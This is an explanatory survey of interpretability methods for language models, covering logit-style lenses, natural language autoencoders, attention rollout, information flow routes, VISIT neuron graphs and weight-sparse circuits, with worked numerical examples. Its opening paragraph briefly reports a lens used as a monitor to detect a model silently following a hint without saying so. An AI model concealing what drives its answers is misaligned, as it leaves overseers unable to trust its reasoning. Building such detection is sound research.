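*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the exchange experiments convincing but predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and produce false positives. It recommends the lens more for forming hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the paper's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 texts. A commenter on the review used a lens to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

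*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test scored prediction of the next token, at which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst. The J-lens also did worse on a second test, which scored prediction of the following five tokens and is closer to the lens's purpose. Neither test covered intermediate steps, so the results don't contradict the spider experiment, but they give users of GPT-2 little reason to switch from the logit lens.

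### Sentences instead of single tokens

Natural language autoencoders describe a vector in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a vector into text and a shortened copy to turn the text back into the vector. The shortened copy recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the vectors from the texts. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the texts suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data. The texts contain false details, such as a particular king when the prompt mentions only a dynasty. The researchers found that the general theme of a text was more reliable than its details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at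 neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the vector, not that the description is true. If the first model always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and the second learned to reverse this, the reconstruction could be perfect even though the description was wrong. The first model may also just paraphrase nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The descriptions therefore did more than copy the text, although the hints may have given the word away.

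## Tracing a prediction back through layers and heads

Several tools link a network's layers into a flow graph that traces one prediction back to the input. They do this because decoding a vector into words shows what a layer holds but not which tokens, heads or blocks supplied it, and a picture of one head's attention covers only one step of the route.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method that needs only the attention weights. Attention rollout averages the weights of all the heads in a layer, mixes the result half and half with the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

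$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Here *W*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the grid of averaged attention weights in layer ℓ. The identity matrix *I* stands for the residual stream, in which each position keeps its own vector. Each entry of *R* is one input token's share of one final vector.

In a two-layer model with a causal mask and the text "nurse She", the attention from "She" to "nurse" might have a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, with the rest going to "She" itself. Mixing in the residual stream halves these weights to 0.3 and 0.1. "Nurse" can reach the final vector at "She" by two paths. The direct path in layer 2 contributes 0.1. The other path enters "She" in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2, contributing 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The rollout is the sum, 0.37, which is almost twice the 0.2 that a picture of layer 2 would show.

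Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared this ranking with the one from attention. At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the raw weights. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, they compared attention with gradients, and the correlations were much lower, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

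Attention rollout omits most of the model, including the value and output matrices, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward blocks. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) list these omissions in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* and decline to treat the result as a causal explanation. Because rollout leaves out value vectors, a position with a large attention weight counts in full even if its value vector is tiny. Averaging across heads also hides specialised ones. If one head in twelve gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.075. The equal split between attention and the residual stream is assumed rather than measured.

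Attention sinks make rollout particularly misleading for models like GPT-2. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the causal mask biases the method towards early tokens, and multiplying across layers makes the bias worse. If every position gives the first token 0.8 of its attention, each layer moves at least 0.4 of the remaining share to that token. After twelve layers, at most 0.6<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.002 is left for the other tokens. The rollouts for different positions then look almost the same. Biccari and colleagues measured a similar convergence with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic data, and point out that this isn't in itself evidence that a model has learned anything.

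### Scoring each contribution

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph from the vectors that the model adds, instead of from attention weights. The graph's nodes are the vectors at each position after every attention and feed-forward block, and its edges are the terms that sum to each node. In an attention block, each head adds one term for each position it can attend to. That term is the position's value vector multiplied by the output matrix and the attention weight.

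The program works downwards from the prediction:

1. It starts with the final vector at the position that predicts the next token.
2. It scores every term in the sum that produced this vector.
3. It drops the edges that score below a threshold τ, such as 0.04.
4. It moves to the nodes at the lower ends of the remaining edges and repeats the last two steps until it reaches the input.

The score measures how close a term lies to the sum. If *y* = *z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z<sub>m</sub>*, then

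$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute values of the coordinates. For a sum of (4, 2), which has a size of 6, the scores might be:

| Term | Vector | Distance from (4, 2) | Proximity | Importance |
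|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Head A, from "Italy" | (0.9, 1) | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| Head B, from "The" | (0.1, 0) | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With τ = 0.04, the graph keeps the first two edges and drops the third. The program then sums the scores of all heads that link the same two positions, so the graph has one edge for each pair.

The threshold applies to each edge of the graph separately, not to the whole path. Two consecutive edges with scores of 0.05 both pass a threshold of 0.04, although together they carry only 0.25 per cent of what reaches the top. The threshold is also more likely to keep large units. Ferrando and Voita note that feed-forward blocks tend to score higher than attention heads because the method doesn't split them. If an attention block contributes 0.3 through twelve equal heads, each head scores 0.025, and the same threshold applied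 to single heads removes them all. Ferrando and Voita filtered single heads first in their experiments, but noticed no significant difference from filtering them afterwards.

### What the routes found, and how they compare with patching

Scoring needs only one run of the model, while activation patching needs a new run for every component it tests. Ferrando and Voita's program took 5 seconds on 50 prompts for the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the correct one of two people. They compare this with a published figure of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method.

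On that task the routes consisted largely of heads that earlier patching work had identified. They also included several heads active in nearly every prompt, such as those that attend to the previous token. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting prompts with three different names. Patching doesn't reveal such heads because it measures only differences between two prompts.

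The two methods disagreed on a second task, in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a larger number. The original patching study used a start year ending in 01 as its contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for both kinds of prompt with this contrast, and that the important heads differed only when the year ended in 00. They argue that the result of patching depends too much on the researcher's choice of contrast. The methods may also have disagreed because a head can contribute equally to both prompts while writing a different number into the stream, which patching would detect but a comparison of importance scores would not.

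Because the method needs no contrasting prompts, Ferrando and Voita could also apply it to ordinary text. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 they found:

- Heads that take most of their information from the previous token were nearly always the most important heads in their layers.
- Some heads in the lower layers join the pieces of a split word. They matter for the later pieces and hardly at all for the first.
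- Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text. The heads for code and for languages other than English were different again.
- The first full stop in a text often acts like the start marker, even in "St. Thomas". Its vector passes through most layers almost unchanged, and later tokens treat it as they treat the marker.

Ranking heads on general text alone can miss the domain-specific ones. The result for full stops needs careful interpretation because the score is relative. A block that adds a vector of normal length will score near zero if the vector already in the residual stream is very long.

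### Opening up the graph in the LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan et al., 2024) describes an interactive program from Meta that applies this method. The user enters a sentence and clicks on a position to see the routes behind its prediction. Lines show the important attention edges, squares show the important feed-forward blocks, and a slider sets the threshold for importance.

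Clicking on a line brings up the head most responsible for it, with two grids. One shows the head's attention weights, and the other shows its contributions, which take the value vectors into account and are often much sparser. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token may have an almost empty contribution grid. Comparing the two grids is a quick way to check any pattern seen in BertViz.

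Clicking on a square lists the neurons that contributed most at that step. These may not be the most active ones, since a very active neuron can have small output weights. The user can also decode any vector, head or neuron with the logit lens.

Meta's *LLM Transparency Tool* has built-in support for GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and users can edit a settings file to add other models that the TransformerLens library supports. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters on a single machine. Its README explains how to install it with Docker or Conda.

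### InTraVisTo: a heatmap, a flow diagram and an injection

InTraVisTo, whose mixed input and output decoder was described earlier, combines three functions in one web page. The first is a heatmap laid out like the logit lens's grid, where darker blue means higher probability. The user can switch from a layer's output to the vector between the attention and feed-forward blocks, or decode only what one of the blocks added. Colour can also represent entropy, which measures how spread out the decoded probabilities are, or a block's share of the result.

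Brunello and colleagues compute that share from the lengths of the vectors. For an attention block that adds δ to a stream vector *x*, it is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + \lVert x\rVert_2}$$

where the bars with a subscript 2 mean ordinary length. The formula for a feed-forward block has the same form.

The second function draws a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows the size of a flow. The diagram starts with the prediction at the top and divides the flow at each layer. Suppose 100 units arrive at a position where the feed-forward block has a share of 20 per cent and the attention block 25 per cent. A band of 20 units represents the feed-forward block, but all 100 units continue downwards because the block took its input from the same position. The attention block then diverts 25 units to the positions it attends to, and 75 stay in the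 column. If "nurse" has an average attention weight of 0.4, it receives 10 of the 25.

Between positions, this method is attention rollout, improved by measuring attention's share of the flow instead of fixing it at half. The diagram still splits the attention flow in proportion to average attention weights, so a start marker can get a wide band even if its value vector is short. A full diagram of 32 layers is very tall, but users can restrict it to the strongest attention links.

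The third function replaces a token's direction inside the model. If *h* is the current vector, and *e*<sub>old</sub> and *e*<sub>new</sub> are the decoder's vectors for two tokens, scaled to a length of 1, the tool computes

$$h_{\text{inject}} = h + (h\cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose *h* = (3, 4), *e*<sub>old</sub> = (1, 0) and *e*<sub>new</sub> = (0, 1). Then *h* has a component of 3 along *e*<sub>old</sub>, the old token's direction. The tool removes that component and adds 3 along *e*<sub>new</sub>, the new token's direction, which gives (0, 7). The user can also replace the whole vector or turn off the scaling.

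### Two swapped digits

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate all three functions on an error by Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model. They asked it to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3.

In the heatmap, the probability of a digit usually jumped in the last few layers. For the wrong 3, the jump came one layer later than for the correct digits, and the final probability was lower. When Brunello and colleagues decoded only what the feed-forward blocks had added, an 8 appeared in the fourth layer from the top, around layer 29. They suggest that the model had computed the right digit there but failed to carry it upwards.

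Brunello and colleagues looked for support in the Sankey diagram, where the feed-forward block at layer 29 had 1.7 per cent of the flow and the other contributions at that layer each had at least 1.8 per cent. This is weak evidence, because with rounding the true values could be 1.74 and 1.76. They don't report the same block's share for the digits that came out right, or for other numbers that the model reversed correctly, so readers can't tell whether 1.7 per cent is unusual. A band's width also depends only on the vector's length, so it doesn't show whether the block pushed the prediction towards 8. The heatmap has the opposite limitation. It rescales each vector before decoding it, so a very short vector that points towards "8" would look the same as a long one.

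It would be more useful to measure how much the block raised the logit of "8" relative to that of "3". Ignoring the final normalisation, this increase is the dot product of the block's output with the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If the increase was large and later blocks reversed it, the explanation would look much stronger.

Brunello and colleagues then injected an 8 in place of the 3. The model wrote 432348313, so the first eight digits were now correct but a ninth followed them. In the column for the extra digit, the top token in the lower layers was correctly a line break, but it changed to 3 at about the level of the injection. Brunello and colleagues think that the injected vector disturbed later positions through attention.

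The injection shows that the model can finish the reversal once it has written the 8. But it is weak evidence about the cause of the error, because adding the direction for "8" to the residual stream tends to raise that token's logit regardless of what went wrong earlier. Injecting a 5 at the same place would have been a useful control, because if the model had written 5 just as readily, the success with 8 would be little evidence about what happened at layer 29. Typing the correct digits up to the 8 into the prompt would also have shown whether the injection caused the extra 3.

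### The same update, drawn at different widths

InTraVisTo and the LM Transparency Tool can give different results for the same addition. Suppose the stream holds *x* = (3, 0) and a block adds (−1, 0), which leaves (2, 0). The block's length-based share is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 per cent.

For the distance-based score, the sum has a size of 2 and the update lies at a distance of 3 from it. The difference is −1, so the formula sets the update's proximity to 0. The old vector lies at a distance of 1 and has a proximity of 2 − 1 = 1. It gets an importance of 100 per cent, and the update gets none. Other updates to the same vector give:

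| Update to (3, 0) | Sum | Length-based share | Distance-based importance | Change in a logit equal to the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 25% | 25% | +1 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 25% | 0% | −1 |
| (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | 40% | undefined | −2 |

The length-based share ignores direction, so it is the same for the first three updates. The distance-based score separates updates that add to the result from those that cancel part of it, but it gives all the cancelling updates zero. In the last row both terms are too far from the sum, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is unlikely with hundreds of coordinates and many terms, but it shows that the score works poorly when large vectors cancel.

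A component's only function can be to cancel what other components have added, as when the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers have promoted. A distance-based graph may leave such a head out, while a length-based graph would draw it exactly like a head that promotes the word. Neither score corresponds to the last column, which is what a user asking "why this token?" usually wants to know. InTraVisTo offers another definition as an option, in which a band is wider when the decoded predictions at its two ends are similar. Two flow graphs are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula, and a caption that gives a width as a percentage should include what it is a percentage of.

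### Checking the scores by removing tokens

One way to choose between definitions is to rank the input tokens by each score, remove them in that order, and measure how quickly the model's original response becomes unlikely. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When they removed both words and image patches, the ranking from information flow routes lowered the likelihood faster than rollout's on five of six benchmarks and tied on the sixth. When they restored the tokens instead, information flow routes did better on only four. Measuring the vectors seems to help, but less than one might expect given how much rollout leaves out.

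Both methods have difficulty with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer draws mostly on the reasoning, so the prompt gets little credit. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen-3 8B with another attribution method, AttnLRP, and found that the reasoning's share of the credit grew from about 80 to over 90 per cent as the reasoning got longer. They recommend tracing first from the answer to the reasoning, then from the reasoning to the prompt. Their program, FlashTrace, uses the same proximity score as information flow routes. They describe the score as a measure of information contributed, not of direct causal effect.

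A test of FlashTrace used prompts that set a chain of variables equal to one another, where the relevant tokens are known. With chains of ten steps, the top tenth of FlashTrace's ranking contained 51 per cent of those tokens, compared with 16 per cent for information flow routes. FlashTrace also scores a whole passage at once, which took under 20 seconds for an output of 5,000 tokens. Information flow routes handle one token at a time and took more than 38 minutes.

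Yuan and colleagues add up all the paths through the generated text, much as rollout adds up paths through the layers. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap in a photograph. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches when they counted only direct links to the answer, 51st when they followed the strongest path, and second when they included all paths, such as those through the words "wearing" and "badge". *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses a similar flow graph in training. It builds the graph from attention weights and gives larger rewards to the tokens that carry the most flow from question to answer.

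## Drawing the flow of a prediction between single neurons

VISIT (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) draws one run of a GPT model as a graph whose nodes include single neurons and the small vectors that attention heads work with. In the LM Transparency Tool, a user has to click on a block to see its neurons. VISIT treats each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, so an ordinary feed-forward unit appears as two nodes. The graph covers only the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, plus the keys and values that this position can use from earlier positions.

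### Building the graph

For an attention block, VISIT follows the calculation in order:

1. A layer norm makes a normalised copy of the residual stream. The original and the copy each get a node, with a line between them.
2. The query, key and value that the block computes from this copy share one node.
3. Each head's part of the query gets its own node, with lines to that head's keys at all positions so far.
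4. Each key node leads to the value node for the same position. A head's value nodes all lead to a node for the head's output.
5. The block joins the heads' outputs end to end. In GPT-2 small this gives 768 numbers, each of which multiplies one row of the output matrix. These rows are the block's output neurons.
6. The multiplied rows add up to the block's output, and the model adds this to the residual stream. A separate line for the residual stream runs past the block and joins it at the sum.

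In a feed-forward block, the graph has a chain of nodes for each unit. Suppose the normalised input is (1, 2) and a neuron in the first matrix is (2, 1). Their dot product is 4, and if the activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged, 4 is also the coefficient for the matching neuron in the second matrix. If that neuron is (0.5, −1), it adds 4 × (0.5, −1) = (2, −4) to the block's output. The graph has lines from the input to the first neuron, from the first neuron to the second, and from the second neuron to the sum.

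Drawing all of these chains would take 6,144 nodes for each layer of GPT-2 small, so VISIT prunes the graph. It keeps every head but only the keys and values with the largest attention weights. Of the neurons, it keeps the attention output neurons with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and the feed-forward neurons with the highest and lowest activations. Users can change the number of neurons, ask for particular ones, or draw only a few layers.

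### Words, colours and widths

Each node's label is the top token that the logit lens gives for its vector. The node's colour shows how highly the vector ranks a target word, normally the model's own answer. Red means a low rank. A negative coefficient reverses a neuron's effect, so a red neuron with a negative coefficient may support the answer.

The width of a line can mean three things:

| Line | What its width represents |
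|---|---|
| From a head's query to a key | Attention weight |
| To a neuron that the model multiplies by a coefficient | The coefficient |
| Into a sum | Length of the vector being added |

Widths can be compared only between lines of the same kind, because an attention weight of 0.9 is close to the maximum, while a coefficient of 0.9 may be small.

### From "Japan" to "Tokyo"

Katz and Belinkov use the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" as their main example. At the input to one attention block, the lens gives "Tokyo" a probability below 1 per cent, and the normalised copy of the input decodes to "London". One value the block retrieves comes from the token "Japan" and decodes to words close to the final answer. The two largest heads are labelled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". After the block, the probability of "Tokyo" in the residual stream rises to 25 per cent.

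Two heads can produce a word that neither ranks first. With invented logits:

| | Tokyo | samurai | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japanese" head | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "Cities" head | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 4 |

This account of the real block is plausible, but it is inferred from the labels. One could test it by removing the "Yamato" head and checking whether the model still answers with a city, but not a Japanese one.

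A second example shows how to search a graph. For "Buenos Aires is the capital of", the probability of "Argentina" in GPT-2 small rises from under 1 per cent to about 63 per cent in layer 8. Among the lines from attention heads, the widest comes from head 11, which decodes to "Argentina". Following that head's lines back shows that its largest attention weight is on the value from "Aires".

### Do the labels mean anything?

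Decoding such small vectors might give arbitrary words. Katz and Belinkov tested this on 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is", with the answer "Oslo". They used only prompts that GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, answers correctly, which is about 8 per cent of the dataset. For any two vectors, they compared the 50 tokens that each ranks highest:

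$$I_{50}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_{50}(x_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_{50}(x_2)\,|}{50}$$

If the two lists share 20 tokens, the score is 0.4. Two random lists would score about 0.001.

Decoding the heads' outputs directly gave words unrelated to the block's output. Multiplying each head's output by the output matrix before decoding gave an overlap that rose with depth, apart from a drop in the last layers. VISIT's labels for heads and values depend on this multiplication. Most of the overlap came from the few heads with the longest outputs and, within a head, from the values with the largest attention weights. This supports hiding weakly attended values, though the result is partly to be expected because a sum tends to resemble its largest terms. The results were almost the same on prompts the model got wrong, so they are not specific to recalling facts correctly.

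Queries and keys did much worse. Their top words hardly overlapped with each other or with those of the values. VISIT still labels them by default because a few examples looked meaningful, but those labels are less reliable than the ones on values and heads.

### The indirect-object task

Katz and Belinkov also compared their graph with the results of *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced the indirect-object task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on the task. The difference probably comes from the scoring, since a model can give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" and still rank a third word above both.

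*Interpretability in the Wild* explains most of this behaviour with 26 attention heads. The main groups work in sequence:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this signal to the last position, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. The three strongest are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

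Two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues later studied on web text.

The researchers found these heads by path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes through the model. To find the name movers, they used only routes to the logits that didn't pass through other heads. Replacing a name mover's output this way reduced the correct name's lead, and replacing a negative name mover's output increased it.

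VISIT needs only one ordinary run. In its graph of layer 10, the negative name mover appears in red because it ranks "Mary" last. The lines in the graph show that this head takes its meaning from the value at "Mary", which a table of patching results doesn't show. The attention block's whole output decodes to "John", with "Mary" at about 2 per cent, yet after the model adds this output to the residual stream, "Mary" has almost 93 per cent. The label on an addition is therefore a poor guide to what the stream decodes to afterwards. The addition may be small compared with the stream, and the lens doesn't show their relative sizes.

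Katz and Belinkov present the graph as a way to speed up such research, not as a substitute for patching. The comparison was an easy test because they already knew which heads to look for and showed only one prompt. Their graph couldn't have revealed the backup name movers, which take over only when researchers disable the regular ones.

### Common words and neurons that are always active

While using VISIT, Katz and Belinkov noticed that layer norms change which words a vector decodes to. They averaged the vectors from their CounterFact prompts and decoded the result before and after the first layer norm in layer 15. The top ten tokens included "the", "not" and "a" before the layer norm, but afterwards these were gone and "subsidiaries", "downtown" and "Redmond" had appeared. They describe layer norm as a filter that removes common words before a block compares meanings.

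The layer norm's trained scales and shifts must be what changes the top words, because the lens does its own rescaling anyway. For example, if the first coordinate favours "the" and the second favours "Rome", a vector of (6, 4) decodes to "the". Multiplying the coordinates by 0.5 and 1 gives (3, 4), which decodes to "Rome". The norm filters common words only from the copy that the block reads, so they remain in the residual stream. It is unclear whether this filtering matters for the model's computation, because the block reads the copy with its own matrices, not with the output matrix that the lens uses.

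The graphs also showed feed-forward neurons that were active on nearly every prompt. In each of layers 18 to 23 of GPT-2 medium, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of 4,096 in more than 85 per cent of runs. If activity were random, a neuron would be in that group 2.4 per cent of the time. These neurons have very long output vectors but spread their probability over many tokens. Katz and Belinkov call them regularisation neurons and suggest that they add something close to a constant to the residual stream, but did not test this by switching the neurons off.

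### How ranking by activation misleads

Neurons that are active whatever the prompt will often survive VISIT's pruning, although they explain little about a particular answer. More generally, a neuron's effect depends on what it adds as well as on how active it is:

| | Activation | Change in a logit per unit | Added to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
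| 30 weak neurons | 0.2 each | 0.5 | 0.1 each, 3.0 together |

A graph with room for one neuron would keep A, although B contributes four times as much. It would also omit the weak neurons, which together contribute the most. Ranking neurons by contribution would put B first but would still omit the weak ones.

Katz and Belinkov acknowledge other limitations besides the hidden weak neurons. They used no causal tests and studied only English GPT models, mostly on factual statements. The code supports the GPT-2 family and GPT-J, an open model with a similar design, and would need adapting for other models.

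### Ranking neurons by their effect

Later neuron graphs rank neurons by an estimate of their effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a neuron *v* by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here *v*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on the prompt *x*, and *m* is the output to explain, such as a logit. The formula gives neuron A a score of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and neuron B a score of 2. The program computes the gradient with the attention weights and some other parts of the calculation fixed at their values for this prompt. Unlike VISIT's coefficients, the score includes indirect effects through later neurons.

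They tested the ranking on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". To test a circuit, the part of a model that performs a task, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of that preference, and setting those neurons to their average activations instead removed nearly all of it. The sentences follow a few templates, so circuits for ordinary text may be much larger.

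When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output as nodes instead of its inner neurons, the circuits were about 100 times as large. Yet *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, by default uses "MLP neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream that the block reads from and writes to. It offers the inner neurons as an option.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the graph's 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen number. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, and the "state" group was the only one that did not change the top answer when adjusted. For most of 50 such questions,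 adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are much stronger evidence than labels alone. But the drawing omits the other 234 neurons, and picking neurons for their meaningful descriptions makes a graph look tidier than the model is. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand.

They say that 257 neurons are too many for a person to read easily. A full graph, connecting every neuron in GPT-2 small to every neuron in later layers, would need about 623 million lines for a single position. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that neuron graphs can exceed billions of edges even for fairly small models.

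*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the sorting with a program that groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and affect the output in the same way. Language models then describe the groups. On the Dallas circuit, these descriptions predicted the groups' effects on the output better than human labels did, with an average correlation of 0.81 against 0.65. The descriptions and labels predicted the groups' responses to inputs about equally well. The program had an advantage because it chose the best-scoring of several descriptions.

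*ADAG* also provides evidence against VISIT's practice of reading a neuron by its top tokens. In Llama's first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. Its effect reached the prediction through later layers, and its top tokens don't reflect that. VISIT's feed-forward nodes cover only the last position, so it would not draw such a neuron.

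In many current models, a neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each sign has a different meaning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) therefore describes the two directions separately and labels each node according to its sign on the prompt. It keeps the top 150 neurons per graph.

### Models trained to have few connections

A neuron in GPT-2 small reads from 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to 768, so it has 1,536 connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. The sparsest have about one nonzero weight in 1,000. At that rate, a neuron in GPT-2 small would keep one or two connections. In their circuits, a node is a single neuron or a single coordinate, called a channel, in an attention head or the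 residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight.

Their clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive at any opening quote mark. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening quote mark.
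3. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote mark and the model predicts the matching one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Such a circuit describes the weights, so it applies to every prompt of this kind, whereas a VISIT graph applies to one prompt. In a post with the same title, leogao (2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent".

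Gao and colleagues still had to prune their sparse models, using a program that searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while all the others stayed at their average activations. At the same accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. In a circuit for closing nested lists, a head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did make mistakes on long lists, which supports this explanation. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so this method is impractical for inspecting the largest language models.

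### Two viewers for the sparse models

OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* describes a dashboard for the pruned circuits. The user chooses a model, a task, a pruning run and a number of nodes. For each node, the dashboard shows examples of its activations and the effect of ablating it.

Neuronpedia released another viewer in April 2026, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. It draws one feed-forward neuron in the middle. Vertical lines above the neuron show the residual channels it reads, and lines below show those it writes to. Other neurons connected to the same channels appear at the sides, each with an automatic label. Pointing at a neuron or channel brings up code that makes it strongly positive and code that makes it strongly negative. For example, one neuron is positive at the keyword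 `for` and negative at the function `sorted`.

The release comes with a warning that the work "has not yet been fully validated" and that researchers should be careful with it. The viewer covers only feed-forward blocks, so it can show the two neurons that detect quote marks but not the attention head that carries their signals to the end of the string.

### Readable circuits can still be wrong

OpenAI's dashboard has a different weakness. It displays the results of pruning, and the pruning program can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have by choosing which nodes to remove. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that did an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name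 and "when" after a woman's. The program found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive at men's names in the full model but negative at women's names in the pruned one. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori pruned it 100 times on sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. A user of the dashboard should compare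 a node's activations in the full and pruned models before trusting its label.

Even when a model has few connections, each one may not have a clear role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. The rules held up on new text for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. Their website, Weightpedia, shows individual weights with the text they affect.

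### Models with few active neurons

Limiting how many neurons can be active also keeps the graph small. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 feed-forward neurons in each layer can be active at a position. Even an unpruned graph therefore has at most 40 active feed-forward neurons per position.

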